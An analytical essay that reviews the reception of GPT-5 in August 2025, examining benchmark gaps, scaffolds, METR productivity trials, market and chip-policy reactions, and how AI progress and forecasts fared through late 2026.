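A model can also improve without scoring higher. On AssistantBench, which sets agents questions that require searching the web, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* puts o3 at 38.8% and GPT-5 at 35.2%. Peter Kirgis, a member of the team, reported that GPT-5 guessed less often and was right more often when it did answer. To use invented numbers, if one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 39 right, while another answers 50 and gets 35 right, the second scores lower but gives its user 15 wrong answers instead of 61. Kirgis's finding supports, from outside the company, OpenAI's claim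 that GPT-5 made things up less than o3. That reduction probably mattered more to many users than a few points on a test.

### Why SWE-bench Verified gave two answers

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 fixed 74.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, while an independent run gave about 65%. Part of the gap may come from the 23 problems that OpenAI left out. Counting them all as failures would lower OpenAI's score to about 71%, so the omission explains at most three and a half points of the ten-point gap.

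The rest probably comes from how the testers ran the model. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model its tools, passes back the results and controls when the run ends. OpenAI could choose tools and instructions that suited GPT-5, and it ran the model at high reasoning effort. Independent testers usually put every model in the same simple scaffold. This makes comparisons fairer but may keep every model from performing at its best.

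A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In Princeton's scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced at most 42% of the papers in CORE-Bench Hard. In an updated scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it reached 78%, and 95.5% after the researchers corrected marking errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved. The older Opus 4.1, however, did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% without it. GPT-5 might therefore also have scored higher than 27% in a scaffold built for it.

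These differences were larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which was what mattered to anyone choosing between them. GPT-5 led 74.9% to 74.5% in the companies' own figures but trailed in Epoch AI's independent run, which Wildeford cites.

### Code that passes its tests

For both scores, a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests, but a project's maintainers expect more. METR compared the two standards in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time. None of the code that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge into the project. Even the versions that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, often on documentation, tests or code quality.

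In early 2026, METR asked maintainers to judge AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, GPT-5's score of 65% would fall to roughly a third. This estimate is harsh, because the AI could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, and the maintainers also rejected some of the original human fixes.

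A higher score may not save any time. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to make a fix by hand and 20 minutes to check the AI's attempt. If the attempt is unusable, the programmer still has to do the whole job. If a share p of attempts is usable, the average time is 20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes, so the AI saves time only if more than a third of its attempts are usable. A model that improved by half, from 20% to 30%, would still be slower on average than working by hand. An improvement from 40% to 50% would cut the average time from 56 minutes to 50.

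METR had measured AI's effect on developers' speed in a trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result doesn't apply to GPT-5. But it is a good reason to distrust programmers' impressions of how much a new model speeds them up, and most reviews of GPT-5 were such impressions.

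METR's update in February 2026 suggested instead that AI was speeding developers up. Returning developers from the first trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though in both groups the uncertainty was wide enough to include a slowdown. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance also suggests that they had come to find the tools useful.

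### How to measure usefulness itself

METR compared working with AI to working without it. Marcus's claim was about newer and older models, so testing it would take a different trial. Each person would use o3 for some of their ordinary tasks and GPT-5 for others, with the model chosen at random for each task and not revealed to them. The researchers would measure how long each task took until a colleague or customer accepted the result, including time spent on checking and failed attempts. Company revenue is easier to find, but it also depends on prices, marketing and buyers' hopes.

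Some testers have moved in this direction since GPT-5. Arena (2026) ranks models by how well they do on real users' tasks, using signals such as whether the agent finished the job. By August 2026 it had data from almost 1.8 million sessions. Princeton's team has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard and is working on how reliable agents are, including whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Reliability matters a great deal to a business, and a single accuracy score can't show it.

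Harder benchmarks are a weaker guide to usefulness than they seem. Agents' Last Exam, listed by Snorkel AI, consists of long professional tasks with real economic value, and the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 38.2% of them. But the benchmark includes only tasks whose outcomes can be verified, so it leaves out much office work. If a trial like the one above had compared GPT-5 with o3 and found that GPT-5's users finished no sooner and colleagues accepted no more of their work, Marcus would have been right about that kind of work, no matter how much the scores had risen.

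## What the slowdown story did in markets and in Washington

On the night OpenAI released GPT-5, bettors on Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, cut the company's odds of having the best AI model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour. Quartz called this the market's "harsh verdict" on the model. Over the next few weeks, people also connected GPT-5 with a fall in technology shares and with American policy on selling chips to China. GPT-5 probably had little effect on either, but it gave people in Washington a new reason to dismiss AGI.

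### What the Polymarket traders were betting on

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules of the Polymarket bet. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest text score in LMArena's popular vote at noon on 31 August. Polymarket would use the scores without style control, which discounts the advantage an answer gets from its length and formatting. The rules did not consider benchmarks or how much work a model could do.

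The bet depended on scores without style control. GPT-5 took first place in the ranking that most people quoted, but without style control it had 1,462 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471. *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* had attributed the swing in the odds to traders expecting Google to release Gemini 3 that month, and a commenter on the article pointed out the difference in scores. A simpler explanation is that traders had read the rules and seen that OpenAI was behind.

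The gap was tiny. On a scale like LMArena's, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model depends on the difference in points, d:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 9, Gemini would win about 51.3% of votes against GPT-5, excluding ties. But a bet on Google paid the same whether Google led by one point or by a hundred, and Google would have won even with a tied score, because Polymarket broke ties alphabetically. So a very small difference in votes could justify a very large change in the odds.

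Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that the traders were right about the outcome, since Google won and bets on OpenAI paid nothing. The fall in the odds shows that they had expected GPT-5 to do better with LMArena's voters, but not that they thought it was a weak model. Someone who considered it the world's best model for programming would still have had good reason to bet against it.

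### The fall in technology shares

Share prices fell on Tuesday 19 August, twelve days after the launch. The technology-heavy Nasdaq closed down 1.4%, Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025).

Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, thought the selling was partly set off by an MIT report, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. A longer passage from the report, quoted in Fudzilla's *Tech investors run scared after MIT says most AI projects are useless*, is less dramatic, saying that 5% of integrated pilot projects were producing millions in value and that most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A project can save staff some time without measurably affecting profit and loss.

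The MIT researchers mostly blamed companies' failure to learn how to use the tools or fit them into their work, rather than the quality of the models. The failed projects must have used older models, since nobody could have run a pilot on GPT-5 and measured the return in twelve days. The report is therefore evidence about how hard it is to make money from AI, which could stay hard while the models improve quickly.

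Nolan thought Altman might have made the fall worse. The previous week, Altman had compared enthusiasm for AI with the dotcom bubble of the 1990s. Tairov reports that Altman agreed investors as a whole were too excited, but also thought AI was the most important development in a very long time. These views are compatible, and the investor Ray Dalio, whom Nolan also quotes, had made the same distinction earlier that year when he warned that people were confusing a successful technology with a successful investment.

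None of these explanations depends on GPT-5, and the dates don't suggest that it caused the fall. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had set a record the week after the launch, according to Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls further from its records as Nvidia, Palantir*. The Nasdaq had also dropped more in one day on 1 August, before GPT-5 came out. Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* suggested that the larger factor might be that the shares had become too expensive.

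Later in the month, the chip designer Marvell forecast no growth in its data centre revenue for the next quarter, and its shares fell 19% in a day (Edwards, 2025, *Tech stocks head south as investors see that growth in AI*). Nvidia's data centre revenue grew more slowly than before, partly because it had paused sales of AI chips to China.

GPT-5 may still have made investors more nervous. In the Financial Times article about AI hitting a wall, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the situation to the 1980s, when an earlier AI boom collapsed, and warned that investors could all "run for the exits". But Heikkilä and colleagues found little sign of nervousness that week. Nvidia was close to its highest price ever, and shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, had risen more than 50% in a month.

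### How one product came to stand for the whole field

GPT-5 had a clearer effect on how people talked about AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years. By the summer he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on it. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, considered GPT-5 one of the biggest reasons for the change.

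Companies that changed their vocabulary had not necessarily changed their plans. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the term AGI to escape regulation while OpenAI went on building more powerful models. Tegmark had no proof of the motive, but OpenAI still described AGI as its goal during the GPT-5 presentation.

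The Financial Times was the most explicit in treating GPT-5 as evidence of a slowdown across the whole field, and the way it quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, became part of the dispute. It initially left out the sentence in which he went on to call today's systems "still very limited compared to what's coming". Readers of that first version would have thought he agreed that AGI mattered less now. Brundage explained that he had meant the printed sentence as diplomatic "throat clearing" before his real point.

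Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete that the newspaper restored the missing words without publishing a correction, and he suspected that it had chosen its story in advance. The cut was misleading, and most readers had probably seen the article before the words were restored. But the article also quoted more hopeful remarks by Altman and LeCun, so it wasn't entirely one-sided.

### David Sacks and the H20 chips

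On Saturday 9 August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Doomers, meaning people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, had predicted, he wrote, that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he saw models with similar scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and each model becoming better at different things.

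In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks never mentioned GPT-5 or claimed that progress had stalled. He praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and admitted that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who shared the post on his blog, agreed with it even though he was pleased with GPT-5.

Close competition is some evidence that no company had yet gained a large lead from self-improving AI. But the people Sacks was criticising mostly expected such a lead once AI could do AI research largely by itself, which the models of August 2025 could not do.

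The Financial Times treated the post as a sign that suspicions of a slowdown were already affecting policy. Its example was Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is much less powerful than Nvidia's best chips for training models but still very good at running them. The article reported that Trump had made a deal to restart H20 sales soon after Sacks's post, and Lovely gave the same order of events. The newsletter of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the reversal came first:

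| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The Trump administration blocks H20 sales to China |
| July | The administration reverses that decision |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes promoting exports of American AI technology |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| The following week | Trump announces that Nvidia and its competitor AMD will pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China |

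Only the revenue agreement came after GPT-5. Mowshowitz made this objection at the time, adding that disappointment with GPT-5 had not caused the administration's earlier chip deal with the United Arab Emirates either. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. In his view, Sacks and his colleagues had long wanted American companies to sell as many chips and models as possible, and GPT-5 was just their latest talking point.

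Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute gave the Financial Times some support, saying that the administration's wish to help other countries adopt American AI was probably due to "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off", meaning a very sudden rise in AI's abilities. He may be right, but officials could have held that belief long before August. The leading critics in Congress raised other objections. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the government should not grant licences for technology that would improve China's AI, and he questioned whether the payment was legal.

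GPT-5 mattered more as an argument for keeping the policy. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, wrote that many people in Washington who hardly used AI had asked him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". By early September Sriram Krishnan, the White House senior policy adviser on AI, was calling the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

Krishnan promised to explain his reasons later, and GPT-5 was the only one Mowshowitz had heard so far. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Mowshowitz accepted the claim if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but rejected it for the longer periods that matter to policy, because one disappointing model from one company could not show that major progress was years away. A commenter, Prinz, added that OpenAI could have waited four months and given the name GPT-5 to a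 stronger model it had not yet released.

The administration's goals stayed much the same. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that Krishnan, at an event on 17 September, described the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. This was close to the July plan. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported that Sacks was still attacking pessimism about AI in January 2026. The government also remained interested in what new models could do. In May 2026, according to ThePrint, Krishnan helped arrange for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give it early access to their models so that it could assess them before release.

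### The comparison with DeepSeek

Mowshowitz called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. Mowshowitz thought that R1 was good but well behind the best American models, and that several accidents had made it look better than it was. He argued that similar accidents had made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

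| | R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People believed that it had cost only $6 million | People assumed that it had taken far more computing power than it did |
| First use | A clean app showed the model's reasoning | The router broke, and users lost older models |
| Style | The new style made the model seem better | The new style, and tests of the fast model, made it seem worse |
| Timing | It came at an ideal moment between other releases | Earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive gains |
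| Story | China was gaining momentum | OpenAI was losing momentum |
| Share prices | They fell sharply | They hardly moved |

The comparison explains well how a first impression can go wrong, but it can't establish that this one did. Someone could accept most of the table and still think GPT-5 was a poor model. To show that the first impression was wrong, Mowshowitz needs the separate evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, and that evidence is strong.

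He worried most about the effect on government. This seems to conflict with his claim that GPT-5 changed nothing about chip policy, though both could be true if the disappointment made an existing policy harder to reverse. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that if another company soon released a better model, people might stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

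### Whether small releases teach people to ignore AI

Lovely was concerned about OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing steadily better models so that society has time to notice and adapt. He thought it had worked well at first. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could threaten human survival, and an open letter called for a six-month pause on developing more powerful systems.

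GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 but had the opposite effect. Lovely argued that the two earlier releases had given people unrealistic expectations, so they now dismissed each small improvement. He compared the public to a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

GPT-5 isn't a good test of this, because Altman's promises, the name and the faulty launch all made the disappointment worse, as Lovely acknowledged. Holding models back until they could make a dramatic impression would also have the serious drawback of giving people less time to prepare for what they could do. His argument is stronger as a warning against judging each release only by comparison with the one before.

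He gave the example of gpt-oss, the models OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5 for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI tested whether they could help someone make a biological weapon and concluded that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. Suppose each new open model makes such work 10% easier than the last. Every release would look marginal, but after ten of them the work would be about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), and nobody could withdraw the models people had already downloaded. A fixed limit on what an open model may be able to do would catch this cumulative increase, provided the developer set the limit before the first release and didn't raise it each time a competitor's model came close to it.

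## What happened to AI progress after August 2025

AI progress seemed to slow for about three months after GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, as critics had claimed. By mid-November, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by only 0.3 points, and that gain came from GPT-5 Pro, which gave the same reasoning model more computing power. GPT-5.1, released in November, scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Then Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new models within 24 days, and many programmers changed their minds about what AI could do.

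### The releases of November and December

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Hall (2026) remembers it as the "code red" update in *GPT-5 turning one as OpenAI shares new Agent Plugins standard*.

Willison (2026) wrote in early January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point for coding agents, in which a model edits files, runs the code and keeps working on a task by itself. He thought the models had improved only a little, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line" and solve many much harder programming problems.

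Other programmers Willison quotes were blunter. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of the agents, gave them work he thought would take him months, and they kept getting it right. Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, wrote in the New York Times that he would have paid someone $25,000 to rebuild his website and would have charged a client $350,000 to convert and tidy a large data set. He said he now did such jobs in his spare time on a $200-a-month subscription.

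Benchmark scores showed little of this. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, the best score that Willison noted in mid-November was 77.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5 in August. Opus 4.5, the model programmers praised most, scored 149.97 on the ECI, level with GPT-5. In November, usefulness seems to have risen faster than scores, the opposite of the worry in August.

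The most likely explanation is that the new models could work for longer. Karpathy credited their "long-term coherence and tenacity", which a test of fairly short tasks can't measure well. OpenAI had trained Codex-Max to shorten the record of its work when a session neared the limit of what the model could take in, so it could continue the same task. METR's time horizon did reflect a change. In the figures that Epoch AI reproduces, it more than doubled in about three and a half months, from 137 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 ranged from under two hours to more than 20, and Codex-Max, released the same week, reached only 162 minutes.

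The programmers' accounts call for some caution, since developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Ford's prices are also a poor measure of value, because nobody would have paid $350,000 for most of the projects people now finish at weekends. Woolf's account is better evidence, because he started out doubtful and described the projects in detail.

### Whether progress had sped up

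Epoch AI's December 2025 review of its year's work, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases, not to a slowdown. According to a separate analysis, progress had sped up well before GPT-5.

For that analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on the index. It then compared how well a single straight line and two straight lines that meet at a bend fit those records. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

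A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using two standard scores that penalise extra complexity. A lower score is better on both.

| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The difference of 5.2 in AIC means the evidence favours two lines by a factor of about 13.5 (e^(5.2/2)). Epoch AI also drew new sets of records at random from the original 17, and two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is fairly strong evidence of an acceleration, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

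The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Epoch AI says that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the bend in its trend line comes five months before OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The method may partly explain this gap. Epoch AI fitted two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September 2024 would shift the bend to an earlier date. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, but in October 2024, which fits reasoning models much better. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have been speeding up gradually all along.

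On any of these readings, AI was progressing faster when GPT-5 came out than it had in the days of GPT-4. People who saw GPT-5 as the start of a slowdown were judging the trend by one small improvement.

### From GPT-5 to the record of November 2026

All the scores below come from one estimate of the index, made in September 2026. The last column gives the value of Epoch AI's trend line on each date. The line rises 14 points a year.

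| Date | New record holder | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
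| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

The match is close partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models. A fairer test is to fit a straight line to only the six record-setting reasoning models up to and including GPT-5. That line also rises by 14 points a year, and extending it to 9 June 2026 gives 162.0, half a point below Claude Fable 5's score. The index therefore rose at almost exactly the same rate in the ten months after GPT-5 as it had before.

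Progress still had flat stretches. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and both scored about a point less than Fable 5. By mid-August, a year after GPT-5, the record had not moved for two months and was two points below the trend, which could also have looked like a plateau.

In April 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that progress had been "surprisingly slow". The index was rising at its usual rate that spring, so Pachocki had probably expected progress to be faster than the trend. His remark therefore doesn't seem to support the critics, who had expected progress to be slower than the trend.

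Scores on the index rose more in the autumn, though exactly how much depends on which version is used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it a record 174 and Astra 169. Astra itself had not changed, so its three extra points presumably came from a change in the scale.

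There are two ways to compare Fable 5.2 with GPT-5. One is to subtract GPT-5's fixed score of 150, which makes the gain 24 points. The other way is to add up differences within each version. Sol had 161.1 in the September estimate, Astra was four points ahead of Sol in Lee's figures, and Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of Astra in November:

161.1 + 4 + 5 ≈ 170

By that method the gain over GPT-5 is 20 points. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was between slightly above the trend and the top of the range. The average gain over the 15 months was 16 to 19 points a year. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 23.8 points over 29 months.

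### Longer tasks and open problems

When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Fable 5's lead of 12.5 points over GPT-5 would then mean two and a half doublings, or a time horizon of about 20 hours, compared with METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5. This is only an estimate, and the same method would have been badly wrong for Opus 4.5, which had the same index score as GPT-5 but twice its time horizon. Measuring models with such long time horizons directly had become difficult because METR had few tasks that were long enough.

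In November 2026, METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Linford (2026) reported this estimate in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, and also reported that the start-up Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008. The start-up's system found the proof on the third day. The theorem limits how much faster a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about data with no special structure.

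The clearest examples of what no August 2025 model could do come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a version checked step by step by computer. The company also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the checked version in November.

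GPT-5 had failed most of the problems on FrontierMath, which have known answers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the hardest group of problems, Opus 4.5 scored less than 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%, all with the same tools and at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5 came six and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

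Models improved less at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for very hard or very long tasks but thinks it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He also reports that Ethan Mollick, who had defended GPT-5, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning superb at some things and oddly weak at others. Altman's remark in August 2025 that chat had little room left to improve has held up quite well.

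### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newport: AI may not get much better, at least for a while | True until mid-November 2025, then wrong |
| Newport: steady but gradual advances over the next few years | Right about steady, doubtful about gradual |
| Newport: programming will change dramatically | Right |
| Newport: AI may not massively disrupt the job market | Too early to judge |
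| Marcus: GPT-5 will go on inventing facts and reasoning unreliably | Right, but easy to get right |
| Marcus: GPT-5 is unlikely to lead for more than a couple of months | Narrowly wrong on the ECI |
| Marcus: AGI will come by other methods, perhaps in the 2030s | Still open |
| Zitron and Marcus: a market of $50 billion to $100 billion | Almost certainly too low |
| Wildeford: existing trends will continue | Right until summer 2026, then slightly low |
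| Epoch AI, December 2025: growth in ability could soon slow | No sign of it after eleven months |

Newport's prediction of gradual progress is the hardest to judge, because he never said how fast "gradual" was. His own standard was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which people could notice without charts. By that standard, a casual ChatGPT user might still agree with him, but a programmer or mathematician would not. He deserves some credit for singling out programming as a field AI would transform. On jobs, he was responding to Dario Amodei's warning about the next one to five years, most of which have yet to pass.

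Marcus expected a competitor to overtake GPT-5 within a couple of months. Google took 103 days to do so on the index. His forecast looks better on other rankings, since Google already led LMArena's popular vote without style control at the end of August. His predictions about errors came true, as almost identical predictions had for GPT-4.

The forecast about money is easier to check. Ed Zitron, a writer who is very critical of the technology industry, and Marcus had put the market for generative AI at $50 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic alone took $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is a rate of $68 billion a year, so all the other companies together would need only $32 billion a year to push the total past the higher figure. Working back from the growth rates in the same report, Anthropic's revenue for the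 first three quarters comes to about $33 billion:

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth over the previous quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | | $4.7 billion |
| Second | 144% | $11.6 billion |
| Third | 47% | $17.0 billion |

If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, one company will have reached the bottom of the forecast range within the calendar year. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. People still have reason to doubt that the business can pay for its data centres, though customer demand is no longer in question.

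Peter Wildeford's forecast was the most accurate. He had said that GPT-5 was on trend and saw no reason to expect a break in either direction, and the trend then held for at least ten months. If METR is right about Anthropic, the forecast's main weakness is that it left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

Some wrong forecasts were still reasonable when people made them. The trouble with Orion, Behemoth and Grok 3 was public knowledge by August 2025, and it gave people good reason to doubt that ever larger pretraining runs would pay off. Even in December, Epoch AI, which was not a critic of GPT-5 and had more data than almost anyone, warned that reasoning training might soon reach the limits of the available computing power and that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 could slow as a result. The broader claim that AI as a whole was near its ceiling was harder to defend,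 because METR had published GPT-5's time horizon at the launch, and it was close to the long-run trend.

### Which methods produced the gains

Marcus has not treated the later progress as disproving his view that scaling alone was not enough. The gains support that view if they came from the symbolic methods he sees in tools such as Claude Code.

This is partly true, because a coding agent relies on ordinary software to run its programs and report the errors. In December 2025 Willison had GPT-5.2 translate a program for reading web pages from Python into JavaScript, which took four and a half hours. The original came with a large collection of tests, which the agent could run to find its own mistakes. Without them, the model would have had to judge its work by reading the code.

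But Claude Code existed before November 2025, and so did compilers and test collections. Ford had been using Claude Code for some time when it "suddenly got much better", and the change that month was in the model. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, gives a similar account in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A few weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, he noticed that he was programming only through the agent, and he uninstalled his code editor. He has an obvious interest in praising the product, but he had the same interest in the months before. The tools were probably necessary, and a better neural network made them much more useful. That network is also far from the lasting internal model of the world that Marcus thinks AGI needs.

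Newport thought that pretraining had stopped producing gains and that post-training could only tune what was already there. But *AI progress, after 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025), an essay by a technology investor, quotes Google's Oriol Vinyals crediting Gemini 3 to "better pre-training and better post-training". If he was right about pretraining, it was still producing gains. If most of the improvement came from post-training instead, tuning could achieve far more than Newport suggested when he compared it to a car mechanic's work.

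The same essay cites Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini 3. He described hundreds of people combining thousands of small improvements to data, training and infrastructure, with no single breakthrough. His account matches neither the simple recipe of making the model bigger, which Marcus attacked, nor the new kind of AI Marcus wanted instead. Anthropic's results support this account, since most of its 2026 models took no more training compute than OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4.5. But GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far.

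By late 2026, METR thought that most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic probably came from AI helping with the research. This cause had played little part in the arguments over GPT-5, though Garrison Lovely had named it in August 2025 as the one thing that might bring back jumps as large as GPT-4's. Outsiders can't easily check how much it contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.
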